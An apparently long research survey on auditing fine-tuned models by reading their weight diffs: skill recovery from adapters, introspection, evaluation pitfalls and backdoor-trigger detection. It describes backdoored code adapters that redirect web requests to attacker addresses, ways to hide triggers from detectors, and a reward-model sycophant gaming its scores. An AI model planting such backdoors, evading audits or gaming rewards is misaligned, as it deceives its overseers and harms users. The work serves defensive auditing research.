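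The soft-prompt reader gets about one bit for the same document. The largest gap among its five variants, 0.006 nats per token, comes to only about 9 bits. Naming the skill would take 13.4 bits, enough to pick one item out of about 10,800. This reader still predicts the document better than the keyword readers do, because it has learned what skill documents are generally like. It ignores the adapter, and measuring only the loss with the right adapter would not reveal this.

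As with LoRAcle, a wrong adapter makes the reader's predictions worse than having no adapter, so the figure of 5,260 bits overstates how much the right one helps. With no adapter attached, the better version's loss is about 1.74 nats per token, and the right adapter lowers it by 1.45, or roughly 2,000 bits per 1,000 tokens. The writer typically gives each correct token a probability of about 75% with the right adapter, 18% with none and 2% with a wrong one. The advantage over the keyword readers is still more than tenfold.

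The soft-prompt reader seems to fail because a general rule for turning an adapter's numbers into text is hard to learn. The adapter can hold enough information, since it has millions of numbers, far more than a document needs. The soft prompt is also wide enough. When Swadha and colleagues trained the reader on only eight skills, it learned to use the adapter completely, and its loss fell to zero. With the full training set, it barely used the adapter even on the skills it had trained on, so overfitting can't be the explanation.

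The Executing Writer doesn't need such a rule because it runs the adapter inside Qwen. The compiler made each adapter so that Qwen could write out the document with the adapter attached. Running it therefore produces activations that already favour the document's words, and the writer only has to turn them into text. Reading the adapter's numbers alone may still work with a better encoder, since *LoRAcles* describes readers that learn to use the weights.

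*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when given a one-page summary of each weight change. When given a comparison of outputs from before and after the change instead, it flagged 41, along with one of 48 clean adapters. The summaries were part of the problem, because one table covered only matrices that these adapters leave unchanged. On a different set of 47 backdoored updates, the same model flagged 40 from the weight summaries.

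### Adapters that recite and adapters that behave

To find out what makes an adapter readable, Swadha and colleagues trained new recitation adapters, which store a skill document word for word, and new behavioural adapters, which learn only from answers the document shaped. The skills came from SkillsBench, a public benchmark of 41 skills that no reader had trained on. With no further training, the Executing Writer recovered 80% to 84% of the prose instructions from recitation adapters of rank 16 and 90% to 93% from those of rank 64. Both ranks had stored the documents perfectly, so the higher rank only made the text easier to read back.

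The recovered documents also improved Qwen's scores on 323 tasks that depend on specific instructions in the skills. Qwen scored 55.5% with no skill and 77.0% with the original document in its prompt, a gain of 21.5 points. With the documents recovered from rank-64 adapters, it scored 73.8% and 75.1%, achieving 85% and 91% of that gain.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, also used the recovered documents in four of SkillsBench's own tasks. It passed 3 of 32 runs with no skill, 17 with the originals, and 15 and 13 with the documents from the two versions of the writer. On a task about detecting network intrusions, it passed five of eight runs with the original, five of eight with one recovered document, and none with the other. So two documents with similar coverage can differ in the one detail that a task needs, though four tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

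These results weaken the claim in *LatentSkill* that compiling a skill into an adapter exposes it less than storing it as plain text. The paper tested this with prompts that try to extract the skill, but the reported scores measure how well the agent still did its task under attack, not how much of the skill document leaked. Anyone who has the adapter file and the base model can do much more than send prompts. Swadha and colleagues conclude that releasing only the weights doesn't keep a skill private.

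Qwen generated the training data for the behavioural adapters. It wrote about 240 requests for each of the same 41 skills and answered them with the document in its prompt. The adapters then learned to give those answers without the document in the prompt.

Developers have practical reasons to make adapters this way. *Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) uses almost the same method to replace a software agent's skill documents with adapters. The agent solved 65 of 210 tasks with the adapters, 54 with the full documents in the prompt, and 59 with neither.

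| What the model had | Score on the 323 tasks | Share of the original's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 55.5% | 0% |
| Original document | 77.0% | 100% |
| Document recovered from a rank-64 recitation adapter | 73.8–75.1% | 85–91% |
| Behavioural adapter, no document | 65.6–68.0% | 47–58% |
| Document recovered from a rank-64 behavioural adapter | 54.6–55.7% | −4% to 1% |

The behavioural adapters had clearly learned a good part of the skills, since attaching them gave 47% to 58% of the benefit. But the Executing Writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the prose instructions from them, and the documents it wrote were useless. The wrong-adapter control scored higher, at 8.3%, because a document for a different skill shares some standard phrases with the right one.

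The writer had been trained only on adapters that store their documents, so it may have learned to trigger recitation, which a behavioural adapter can't produce. Swadha and colleagues tried to correct this by training a writer on 45 behavioural adapters for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. This second writer came to depend on the adapter, with a gap of about 0.7 nats per token, but it soon memorized its training documents. On eight new skills it recovered 7.3% of the content, against 1.2% with a wrong adapter, though with so few skills the difference could be due to chance. It tended to get the general area right and miss the specifics. For a skill about drawing architecture diagrams, for example, it wrote a document titled "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation".

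Forty-five adapters is a very small training set. In the hidden-topic experiment with DIT, a reader trained on 36 diffs also did poorly, and its grades kept rising until it was trained on more than a thousand. Those diffs had also been trained on behaviour, so behavioural adapters can in principle be read. But a topic can be named in a few words, while a skill document may contain dozens of separate instructions, each affecting only some of the model's answers.

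A cheaper method is to exaggerate what the adapter does. At each step, the next token is drawn using the score

log p' + α(log p' − log p)

where p' is the token's probability with the adapter and p its probability without it. With α = 1, this is the logarithm of p'²/p. If the adapter raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the token's weight becomes 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, the resulting answers contained some of the adapter's particular behaviour, but they did not state the rules behind it. On adapters made with the earlier recipe of about 240 requests per skill, they were no help.

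### An agent that watches both models

A behavioural adapter can also be studied through its behaviour, without any training. Swadha and colleagues gave a Claude agent a tool that ran the base and adapted models on the same task. The agent could find the first step at which the two differed, prompt both for their next action in a situation it described, and test drafts of a skill on the base model. It then wrote a final skill of up to 800 words.

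The main test was ALFWorld, a household game played in text, where a typical task is to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf. The player was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It won 25.4% of 134 unseen games by itself and 81.3% with an adapter trained on 1,477 expert games. The researchers gave each written skill to the player without the adapter and calculated how much of the adapter's gain it recovered:

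R = (skill − base) / (adapter − base)

In single sessions, the skills averaged 58.1%, so R = (58.1 − 25.4) / (81.3 − 25.4), or 58%. The agent saw how often the player, using a draft, chose the same action as the adapted model, but not whether the player won games. In a longer procedure, the *reward loop*, a stronger Claude model revised its drafts over up to five rounds and saw how many practice games the player won with them. This raised R to 71%.

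The controls change the meaning of these figures:

| What the agent could study | Games won | Share of the adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, right adapter | 58.1% | 58% |
| Single session, another task's adapter | 52.1% | 48% |
| Single session, ten expert games, no adapter | 58.8% | 60% |
| Reward loop, right adapter | 65.3% | 71% |
| Reward loop, no adapter | 67.3% | 75% |

The reward loop worked just as well without the adapter. The expert games had taught the adapter to do what any competent player does, and a capable writer can work most of that out from the rules of the game and a record of wins and losses. The six single sessions with the right adapter produced skills that won from 42% to 72% of the games, so the six-point lead over the wrong adapter could easily be chance.

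Asking the adapted model to write its own skill worked much worse. The player won 14.9% of games with that skill, fewer than with no skill.

A skill that wins games may also be a poor description of the adapter. The adapted model won none of the 17 games that require two objects, while the base model won 24% of them. Fine-tuning had evidently removed an ability, and a full description of the change would have to include that loss. The skills from the reward loop won 35% to 43% of these games, because a sentence about going back for the second object is easy to write and to follow. This improvement raises R, even though the sentence describes the adapter's behavior incorrectly.

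A written skill can be used with models that the adapter doesn't fit. One skill from a single session raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 5.2% to 54.5%. But much of that model's trouble had been invalid commands, which any skill would help fix. Skills written without the adapter also transferred about as well as those written with it in the reward loop.

### Behaviour that nobody could guess

The adapter made a clear difference when it had learned something arbitrary. Swadha and colleagues had an adapter from an earlier project. It converts a command for Docker, a program that runs software in containers, into the equivalent configuration file. The correct file follows conventions that can't be worked out from the command, such as a fixed project name. The table compares skills written from the right adapter with those written from another task's adapter.

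| Task | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Docker configuration files | 0.212 | 0.000 |
| Sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule | 0.873 | 0.645 |
| Calculating fees | 0.467 | 0.394 |
| Writing in a house format | 0.908 | 0.893 |

The difference is statistically reliable only for the Docker and ticket tasks. The Docker result is especially useful because nobody built that adapter to be read back. A score of 0.212 means 21.2% of the files matched the reference exactly, while the adapter reached 59.5%. With a stronger Claude model as the writer, the average was 26.3%. If partly correct files also count, the skills that model wrote recovered about 84% of the adapter's gain, after the agent had sent the adapter only two to four test commands.

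Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, reached a similar conclusion by having models repeatedly rewrite expert skills without feedback. After thirty rounds, agents that used the rewritten skills scored an average of 15 points lower on SkillsBench. The models first dropped what they would not have written on their own, and restoring it recovered much of the loss. An expert's document is valuable largely for the parts a model can't guess, and even a reader that guesses well will miss those parts.

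To test arbitrary behaviour in ALFWorld itself, Swadha and colleagues trained two more adapters on expert games with one pointless step added. Under rule A, the player types "inventory" just before the winning action. Under rule B, the player types "look" right after first picking something up. The adapted models won while following their rules in 87% and 85% of games respectively, and the base model never did.

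In 10 of 12 sessions, the agent's skill contained the right rule, and it never contained the wrong one. In two other sessions, the agent studied ten expert games instead of the adapter. All ten games followed rule A, but the agent missed it both times. A pointless step is easy to overlook in a record of good play, but it stands out when one model takes it and the other doesn't. When the researchers gave the agent a ready-made list of the points where the models first differed, it found rule A in all six sessions.

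The player rarely followed the rules that the agent had found. It won while following the rule in 0.5% of games for rule A and 5.3% for rule B. A skill that simply stated the rule raised these figures to only 3% and 19%, so the written skills were not the main problem. With rule A stated, the player typed "inventory" at some point in 84% of games, but just before the last action in only 7.5%. To time it correctly, the player would have to predict that its next action would win. If the researchers had scored the skills only by the player's behavior, they would have dismissed ten correct descriptions.

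They then looked for rules that the player could follow from text and found two. One was to check the inventory right after first picking something up, and the other was to examine the object just taken. Depending on the session, skills from the reward loop led the player to win while following the first rule in 9% to 41% of games and the second in 0% to 22%. The adapted models reached 78%.

The hidden rules also left traces inside the models, which were clearer in the activations than in the weight changes. Applying the logit lens to the weight changes did not reveal the rules, because most of the game's command words ranked first for some direction in every adapter, including the one with no hidden rule. For the activations, the researchers averaged the difference between the adapted and base models over 200 game situations, then subtracted what the three ALFWorld adapters had in common.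 At layer 26, "inventory" was the top word for the rule A adapter but ranked 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, the researchers picked the layer after seeing the results, and an investigator with a single unknown adapter would have no closely related adapters to use for the subtraction.

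## How can one tell whether a description is true?

Swadha and colleagues could check whether their agent had found the right hidden rule because they had trained it into the adapter. Even when the rule is known, a description can be true by one standard and false by another, because it can be compared with the behaviour the builder intended, the contents of the training data, or what the model does now.

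### Three answer keys

The three can differ for the rare-quirk models that Shenoy and colleagues built, some of which never showed their quirk in tests. One model's quirk was to begin every statement with a made-up time of day and weather. Suppose this model never showed its quirk in tests.

| Description | Builder's intention | Training data | Behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens statements with an invented time and weather | True | True of 6% to 15% of the replies | False |
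| It answers like an ordinary assistant | False | True of the other replies | True |

The introspection adapter learned from such models to give the first description. That description might be useful to someone who wants to know where a model came from, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to release the model to customers.

A rate of 0% in a test also doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent, because other prompts might bring it out.

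For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model had its intended behaviour by running it through 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10, and every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But they didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an investigator could find a real fault and still get no credit for it. A description of a fault that Llama already had is true of M' but wrong as an account of what fine-tuning changed, so a check on behaviour has to test M as well.

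### Five tests of one description

Researchers have five main ways to test a description:

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with a label the reader never trained on | The reader memorized the answer | Whether the label is right |
| Give the reader a wrong diff or random numbers | The reader ignores the diff | Whether it reads the diff correctly |
| Count the claims that the label doesn't support | The reader pads its answer with guesses | Whether an extra claim is a real side effect |
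| Use it to predict answers to new prompts | The claims make no difference to behaviour | Behaviour that those prompts don't trigger |
| Give it to the base model as an instruction | The text is too vague to act on | Whether the text came from the diff |

Suppose a company fine-tunes a travel assistant to recommend trains over planes. A reader examines the changes in the weights and writes that the model recommends trains, gives prices in euros and warns about strikes.

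The label is "recommends trains over planes", and nothing like it appeared in the reader's training data. The description includes the label, so a judge marks it correct. If the judge looks only for the label, the description's other two claims don't affect the score.

Next, the investigator runs the reader on ten unrelated diffs. The claims about trains and strikes never appear, but the claim about euros appears six times, so the reader probably makes it often regardless of the diff. Running the reader on random numbers shows what it writes when it has no information about any fine-tune. Running it on an unrelated diff also shows whether its description depends on the diff's content.

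Testing a reader with the wrong adapter can show that its good score didn't depend on the adapter. The soft-prompt reader had the highest score of any skill reader that used only the weights, but it scored almost the same, 22.5%, when Swadha and colleagues gave it another skill's adapter. They also tested the version of the Executing Writer that receives keywords and retrieved text in addition to the adapter. Its score fell almost to zero when they attached a wrong adapter but left the correct text in place. This shows that it relied on the adapter, but not that its descriptions were correct.

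The third test finds that the label supports only one of the three claims, which makes 67% of the description unsupported. Some of that could be true, because fine-tuning often has effects that nobody intended. To find out, the investigator sends 100 new travel questions to both models and counts the replies that fit each claim:

| Claim | M | M' |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the train | 30 | 80 |
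| Gives prices in euros | 40 | 41 |
| Warns about strikes | 3 | 21 |

The strike warnings are a real side effect that the label omits. The claim about euros is true of 41 replies from M', but it does not describe a change, because M gives prices in euros just as often. If the company had also taught the model to promote one airline after a secret code, none of the 100 questions would reveal it.

Swadha and colleagues built a version of the prediction test that needs no judge. They first collect the answers that a model gives with the original skill document in its prompt. Then they measure how likely the model finds those same answers with the recovered document, with the original, and with neither:

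fidelity = (log P_recovered − log P_none) / (log P_original − log P_none)

If the log-probability is −70 with the recovered document, −60 with the original and −100 with neither, the recovered document provides 30/40, or 75%, of the original's help. A document that contains nothing useful scores about zero, even if it is well written.

For the last test, the investigator puts the description in M's prompt and repeats the 100 questions. Suppose M now recommends the train 95 times, up from 30 without the description. That is an increase of 65, while fine-tuning produced an increase of 50, so the description reproduces 130% of the change. A score above 100% is a fault here, and it probably means the description is missing an exception, such as that M' still suggests flying when a trip crosses an ocean. The investigator would remove the part of the description about euros, keep the part about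 strikes, and look for the exception.

This test is easier to pass if it measures success instead of behaviour, because the base model can succeed without acting as the adapted model does. In the household game, giving the base model skills from single sessions recovered more than half of the adapter's gain in wins. But the share of situations in which it chose the same action as the adapted model rose only from 58.1% to 64.6%.

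A correct description can also fail because M can't carry it out, as happened with the hidden rules about typing "inventory" or "look". In the fee-calculation task, a small Qwen model averaged less than 50% with skills written from the right adapter, but one skill raised Claude Haiku's score from 0% to 96%. So it makes sense to try a description on a stronger model before rejecting it.

### Does the description come from inside the model?

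A description can be correct even if none of its information came from inside the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to methods that put activations into words. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, to test Patchscopes and a describer trained on LatentQA.

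Li and colleagues' first experiment used a test from earlier research. A target model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues also gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. On Llama, the copy and the LatentQA describer both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral, the copy did better than both LatentQA and Patchscopes. High scores on this test therefore can't show that a describer learned anything from the activations beyond what the text contained.

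A further experiment tested whether a describer could recover the text from the activations. A model was trained on 8.8 million passages to do this, and an ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat the LatentQA describer on four of the six kinds of fact. The describer may therefore be working out what the text said and answering from general knowledge, though the result doesn't prove that it is.

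In the third and more direct experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of people who don't exist, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with the names. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used invented names and attributes. The LatentQA describer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. The target models had learned the invented facts, so the information was available. When the describer read the activations of the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers fit the stereotypes better than they fit the facts the model had learned.

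Finally, they reversed the setup by teaching the invented facts to the describers and not to the target. A faithful describer should have found none of these facts in the target. These describers still gave the invented answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute and the method, although the target had never encountered the people involved.

Together, the last two experiments are good evidence that these describers often report their own knowledge. But the models were small and most of the tasks were simple factual questions, so larger describers trained on more varied tasks could be more faithful.

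### Are facts about a diff different?

Goel and colleagues reply that their task avoids this problem because any information about a weight diff is privileged "by construction". The reply is convincing for their hidden-topic experiment, because the question gives no clue to the topic and reconstructing the input would not help.

Requiring a description to contain privileged information is less convincing as a general rule. By Li and colleagues' definition, information isn't privileged if prompting can reveal it, and prompting reveals a lot about many fine-tunes. With the Gemma news models, for instance, the main idea was in the diff, but summarizing a story that the model wrote revealed it about as often as Diff Interpretation Tuning did.

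The reply is also about where a fact is stored, whereas Li and colleagues ask where the describer got it. A reader told only that a company fine-tuned a model on customer-service conversations could say that the model has become more polite and talks more about the company's products, and would probably be right without reading any weights. Similarly, in the experiments with skills, a writer needed the right adapter for the arbitrary Docker files but not for the household game.

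So the reply holds only for behaviour that nobody could guess. For other behaviour, researchers have to run the same reader without the diff and credit the diff only with the improvement over that run.

Li and colleagues' shuffled biographies would also be a good test for readers of weight diffs. Researchers could train adapters on facts that go against a stereotype, then check whether a reader's description matches the facts or the stereotype. *LoRAcle* can get names wrong, and this test would show whether it is filling them in from its own training.

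### Introspection or learned decoding

When an adapter makes a model describe itself correctly, the model may be accessing facts about itself, or the adapter may have learned to translate certain activation patterns into certain sentences, as a separate decoder could.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) propose that a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, doesn't. They trained Llama 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character, and trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the change. Models may do this by working out their answer internally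 and then reporting a property of it. They struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this kind of comparison, pointing out that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two had different training.

By Binder and colleagues' definition, most reports from Diff Interpretation Tuning don't count as introspection. A stronger model that read 270 answers full of basketball would easily name the NBA. The topic is privileged in Goel and colleagues' sense because the question doesn't reveal it, even though the training data does. A preference for wolves that a model picks up from lists of numbers would be a better test of introspection, since another model could read every list without detecting the preference.

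Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. The model must also represent its internal states as states, not merely use them. For example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its activations, but nobody would call that introspection.

Researchers re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that used only the representations of the input words before the first layer did as well as the models. In another experiment, models had to report whether someone had tampered with their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only used the prompt to push them towards a concept. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what kind of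 change it was.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more favourable finding, that the most advanced models do have privileged access to their own policies (how they choose their outputs). That would still leave the question open under Singh and colleagues' standard.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanations follow its behaviour when the training data for the two don't match. The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They took the correct explanations from the model as it was before this training, and used a penalty to keep the trained model's behaviour close to the original's.

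The model's behaviour still drifted a little during training. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, so the training label is "the answer would change to B". After training, the model might answer B in both cases. A model that had only learned to reproduce labels would still say that the answer changes. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model favoured the one that fit its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judgments about moral dilemmas from Reddit and 63% for refusals.

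Guo and colleagues also looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and explanations. They copied activations from one question into another, one position and layer at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model uses much of the same computation for both. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fit the old behaviour better than the new.

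Coupling seems to require labels that mostly fit the model's current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues replaced some labels with random wrong ones, coupling appeared if at least 70% of the labels were right and vanished at 60%. That threshold isn't universal. Labels taken from Llama agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, but Qwen still learned to explain itself better than it explained Llama, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps another model's consistent errors do less harm than random ones. Tolerance of wrong labels might also help explain why Shenoy and colleagues saw no clear harm from labels for quirks that never appeared.

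The result closest to describing a fine-tune comes from an experiment with nonsense questions. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give particular answers to these questions while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It never saw an explanation for a nonsense question, yet it correctly explained its behaviour on them 90.5% of the time. A decoder limited to its training labels would have had trouble doing this. However, each model learned only one task and explained one answer at a time. Summarising everything that fine-tuning changed is much harder, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models are aware of their internal computation.

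### Why published scores are hard to compare

On AuditBench, an agent with the introspection adapter scored 59%, and the dynamic-rank reader from ceselder scored 48.2%. The first method isn't necessarily better, because the two scores measure different things:

| | Introspection adapter | Dynamic-rank reader |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | Versions built on Llama 3.3 70B | Versions built on Qwen3-14B |
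| Who answers | An agent that can also chat with the model | The reader alone |
| Attempts | Ten guesses after an investigation | Six answers to three fixed questions |
| Score | Average over 16 investigations per model | Share of models with at least one right answer |

The number of attempts alone can change a score a lot. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The reader's individual answers were right 13.1% of the time, so this chance would be 57% with six answers and 75% with ten. The actual score with six was lower because the reader tends to be right repeatedly about some models and never about others. An agent's ten guesses aren't independent either, but ten attempts still give any method more chances than six.

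The wording of the answer key also affects the score. Loose paraphrases multiplied ceselder's scores by 1.3 to 2.5, so a reader that should score 30% could score anywhere from 39% to 75%.

Two judges can also disagree about the same text and the same key. Swadha and colleagues had two language models judge whether recovered documents contained each of the original instructions, and the two agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts. The second judge scored every method 7 to 21 points higher than the first. The researchers checked 12 of the disagreements and found the second judge too generous in about 10. In one, it accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as a match for the opposite instruction, "avoid cherry-picking".

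Both judges ranked the two versions of the Executing Writer above all the other methods, so that result is fairly reliable. Smaller differences, such as the gap between those two versions, are less reliable. The first judge put one version five points ahead of the other, but the second put it less than two points ahead, which is within the noise for 37 skills.

Counting with a program avoids some errors of this kind. Swadha and colleagues used a program to count how many of the original's file paths, commands and other identifiers appeared in documents recovered from rank-64 recitation adapters. For one version of the writer, 94.1% appeared, close to the judge's 93.3% for prose instructions. Most descriptions of behaviour contain no identifiers to count, so their scores still depend on a judge.

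## Which changes do the descriptions miss?

A description can be accurate and still leave out the most important change, and hidden triggers are the clearest example. Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) adapter can name the topic that a model brings up after a secret code. They also tried to train an adapter to name the code itself, using the same weight diffs but changing the correct answer from the topic to the three-digit code. The new adapter got 0 of 100 test codes right on each of five base models. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible codes would get about 0.5 right over all 500 attempts, so the result is no different from guessing.

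### Why triggers are hard to report

Goel and colleagues explain the failure by analogy with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a random-looking string. The string is quick to compute, but with a good hash function there is no known practical way to recover the text from it. They imagine a short program that returns "yes" if the hash of its input matches a stored string and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see its two possible outputs, but finding an input that produces "yes" is extremely hard. Similarly, a model might be able to report its hidden behaviour by activating a version of it, but to name the trigger it would have to work backwards from its trigger detector to the input that sets it off.

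They call this partly speculation, and the experiment gives it little support. Someone who knew the format could try all 1,000 codes in a few minutes, which is impossible with a good hash function. A simpler explanation is that the codes appear only in users' messages, so the models learned to recognize them but never to write them. Shenoy and colleagues gave this reason for the missing ciphers in their adapter's reports. The training set may also have been too small, since 4,660 diffs provide fewer than five examples of each code.

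Some triggers do leave a readable trace in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The models are normally accurate, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. To find the phrase, Khilar ran only the base model, recorded how its early layers represent each token in the vocabulary, and calculated how strongly the weight diff acts on each representation.

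The raw scores are almost useless because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in a few harmless fine-tunes. For example, if "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4, it is only half a standard deviation above normal. If "ledger" scores 4.0 against an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is ten standard deviations above normal and moves to the top of the list.

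In the actual test, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of small model. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't hide a trigger as well as a hash function would. But the method finds only one word of the trigger phrase, not what the phrase does. It also works worst on common tokens, which may include the digits in Goel and colleagues' codes. An attacker can defeat it by penalizing high scores for the trigger during training, which did not weaken the backdoor in Khilar's tests.

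Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Khilar points out that this may not apply to backdoors planted by training on poisoned data. In that case the model has to learn to recognize the trigger from examples, which limits how well the trigger can be hidden.

### Triggers defined by meaning

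A trigger can also be a subject or a type of request instead of a fixed code. Such triggers may be easier to report because the base model already represents their meaning. *LoRAcles* describes its readers as the first tool with non-trivial success at putting them into words. The documentation of *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* gives trigger-recovery scores for five readers, each tested on the same 20 held-out models:

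| Adapters used to train the reader | Models with at least one right answer | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 15% | 6.2% |

These scores are well above DIT's zero, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Training on more adapters didn't help here, although it roughly doubled the share of right answers on AuditBench. The drop from 40% to 15% may be noise, since it is a difference of only five models out of 20. Still, there is no sign that training on more documents will solve the problem.

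An investigator can sometimes learn what a backdoor does without finding its trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the main backdoor makes generated code send web requests to a different address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid". The language model that read the weight summaries described this replacement correctly every time it flagged a fully fine-tuned model with the backdoor. That may be enough to decide whether to install an update, but an investigator would also need the trigger to find out whether an attacker has already used the backdoor.

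### What a short description leaves out

Most of the test models have one main change, while ordinary fine-tuning can alter many behaviours at once. Goel and colleagues note that more complex diffs are harder to describe. In the extreme case, the diff turns a randomly initialized network into a fully trained model, and describing it means describing everything the model can do.

By a rough calculation, a 300-word description can hold less than 1% of the information in a typical fine-tuning dataset. According to Thinking Machines, these datasets typically contain megabits or gigabits of information. The description has about 400 tokens, and each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, for a total of about 6,900 bits. This limit is theoretical rather than measured, and it overstates the problem when one rule covers many examples, since "Replies in French" can summarize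 a million training replies. The limit matters more for a model that has learned thousands of separate facts and exceptions.

A description therefore has to be selective, and LoRAcles tend to pick up the most salient change, which may not be the most important one. In the backdoor experiments with generated code, changing one character of an address can send data to an attacker just as effectively as replacing its ending, but the language model was much less likely to flag it. The model flagged 14 of 16 updates when the backdoor replaced the ending with ".localhost", 11 of 16 when it used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 when it added an extra request, and 0 of 12 when it changed a single character.

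A list of behaviours can also leave out their common cause. Introspection adapters described some of the reward-model sycophant's habits, but not its aim of getting high scores. Knowing that aim would suggest where to look for other habits. Someone who knew only that the model adds chocolate to recipes and names colours in Spanish would have no reason to expect them.

A true description can lead to a wrong prediction. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning. The model became slightly more reliable on problems like those in training, but its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length. "It practised mathematics and improved at it" would be a fair summary of the training, but most people who read it would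 expect a higher AIME score.

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on a small, harmless-looking dataset can also remove a model's safety guardrails. A description of such a model might correctly report the dataset's subject but omit the lost guardrails.

### Full-parameter and reinforcement-learning updates

DIT adapters and LoRAcles learn from LoRA adapters that were trained on example texts. The main benchmark, AuditBench, is also limited to LoRA, which all 56 of its models use, as *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* notes. Full-parameter updates can have a different structure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training and finds that LoRA adds strong new directions, which it calls *intruder dimensions*, while full-parameter fine-tuning does not. DIT adapters and LoRAcles may have learned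 to rely on such directions.

Verma compared two reinforcement-learning runs, one with LoRA and one with full-parameter training. The table gives the size of each change relative to the original weights, scaled so that LoRA's change to the feed-forward matrices equals 1.

| Part of the model | LoRA | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrices | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Attention matrices | 1.2 | 7.8 |
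| Output matrix | 0 | 3.1 |
| Input embeddings | 0 | 1.8 |

Overall, the full-parameter change was about seven times as large as the LoRA change. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and the full-parameter run used a 14-billion-parameter model for 200. In both runs, the change was spread across many weights, and no individual weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix.

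The last two rows of the table are a problem for LoRAcles, whose direction tokens come from seven matrices in each layer and contain no information about changes to the output matrix or the input embeddings. Verma attributes the drop on AIME to changes in these two places. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA kept its score of 46.7%. But Verma did not restore the original matrices to see whether the score recovered, so the cause is uncertain. If Verma is right, a LoRAcle could not detect the change that lowered the score.

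Readers also lose information from the matrices they do receive. *LoRAcle* keeps only 16 directions per matrix from every full-parameter diff, although that many directions would capture all of a rank-16 adapter. For three full-parameter fine-tunes of the small model Gemma 3 270M, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports that the 16 strongest directions contained only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix. Some of the rest may be noise, but these directions showed both address endings, the old and the new, in only 10 of 17 backdoored models used to develop the paper's method. The final method therefore also examines the whole change to the last feed-forward block.

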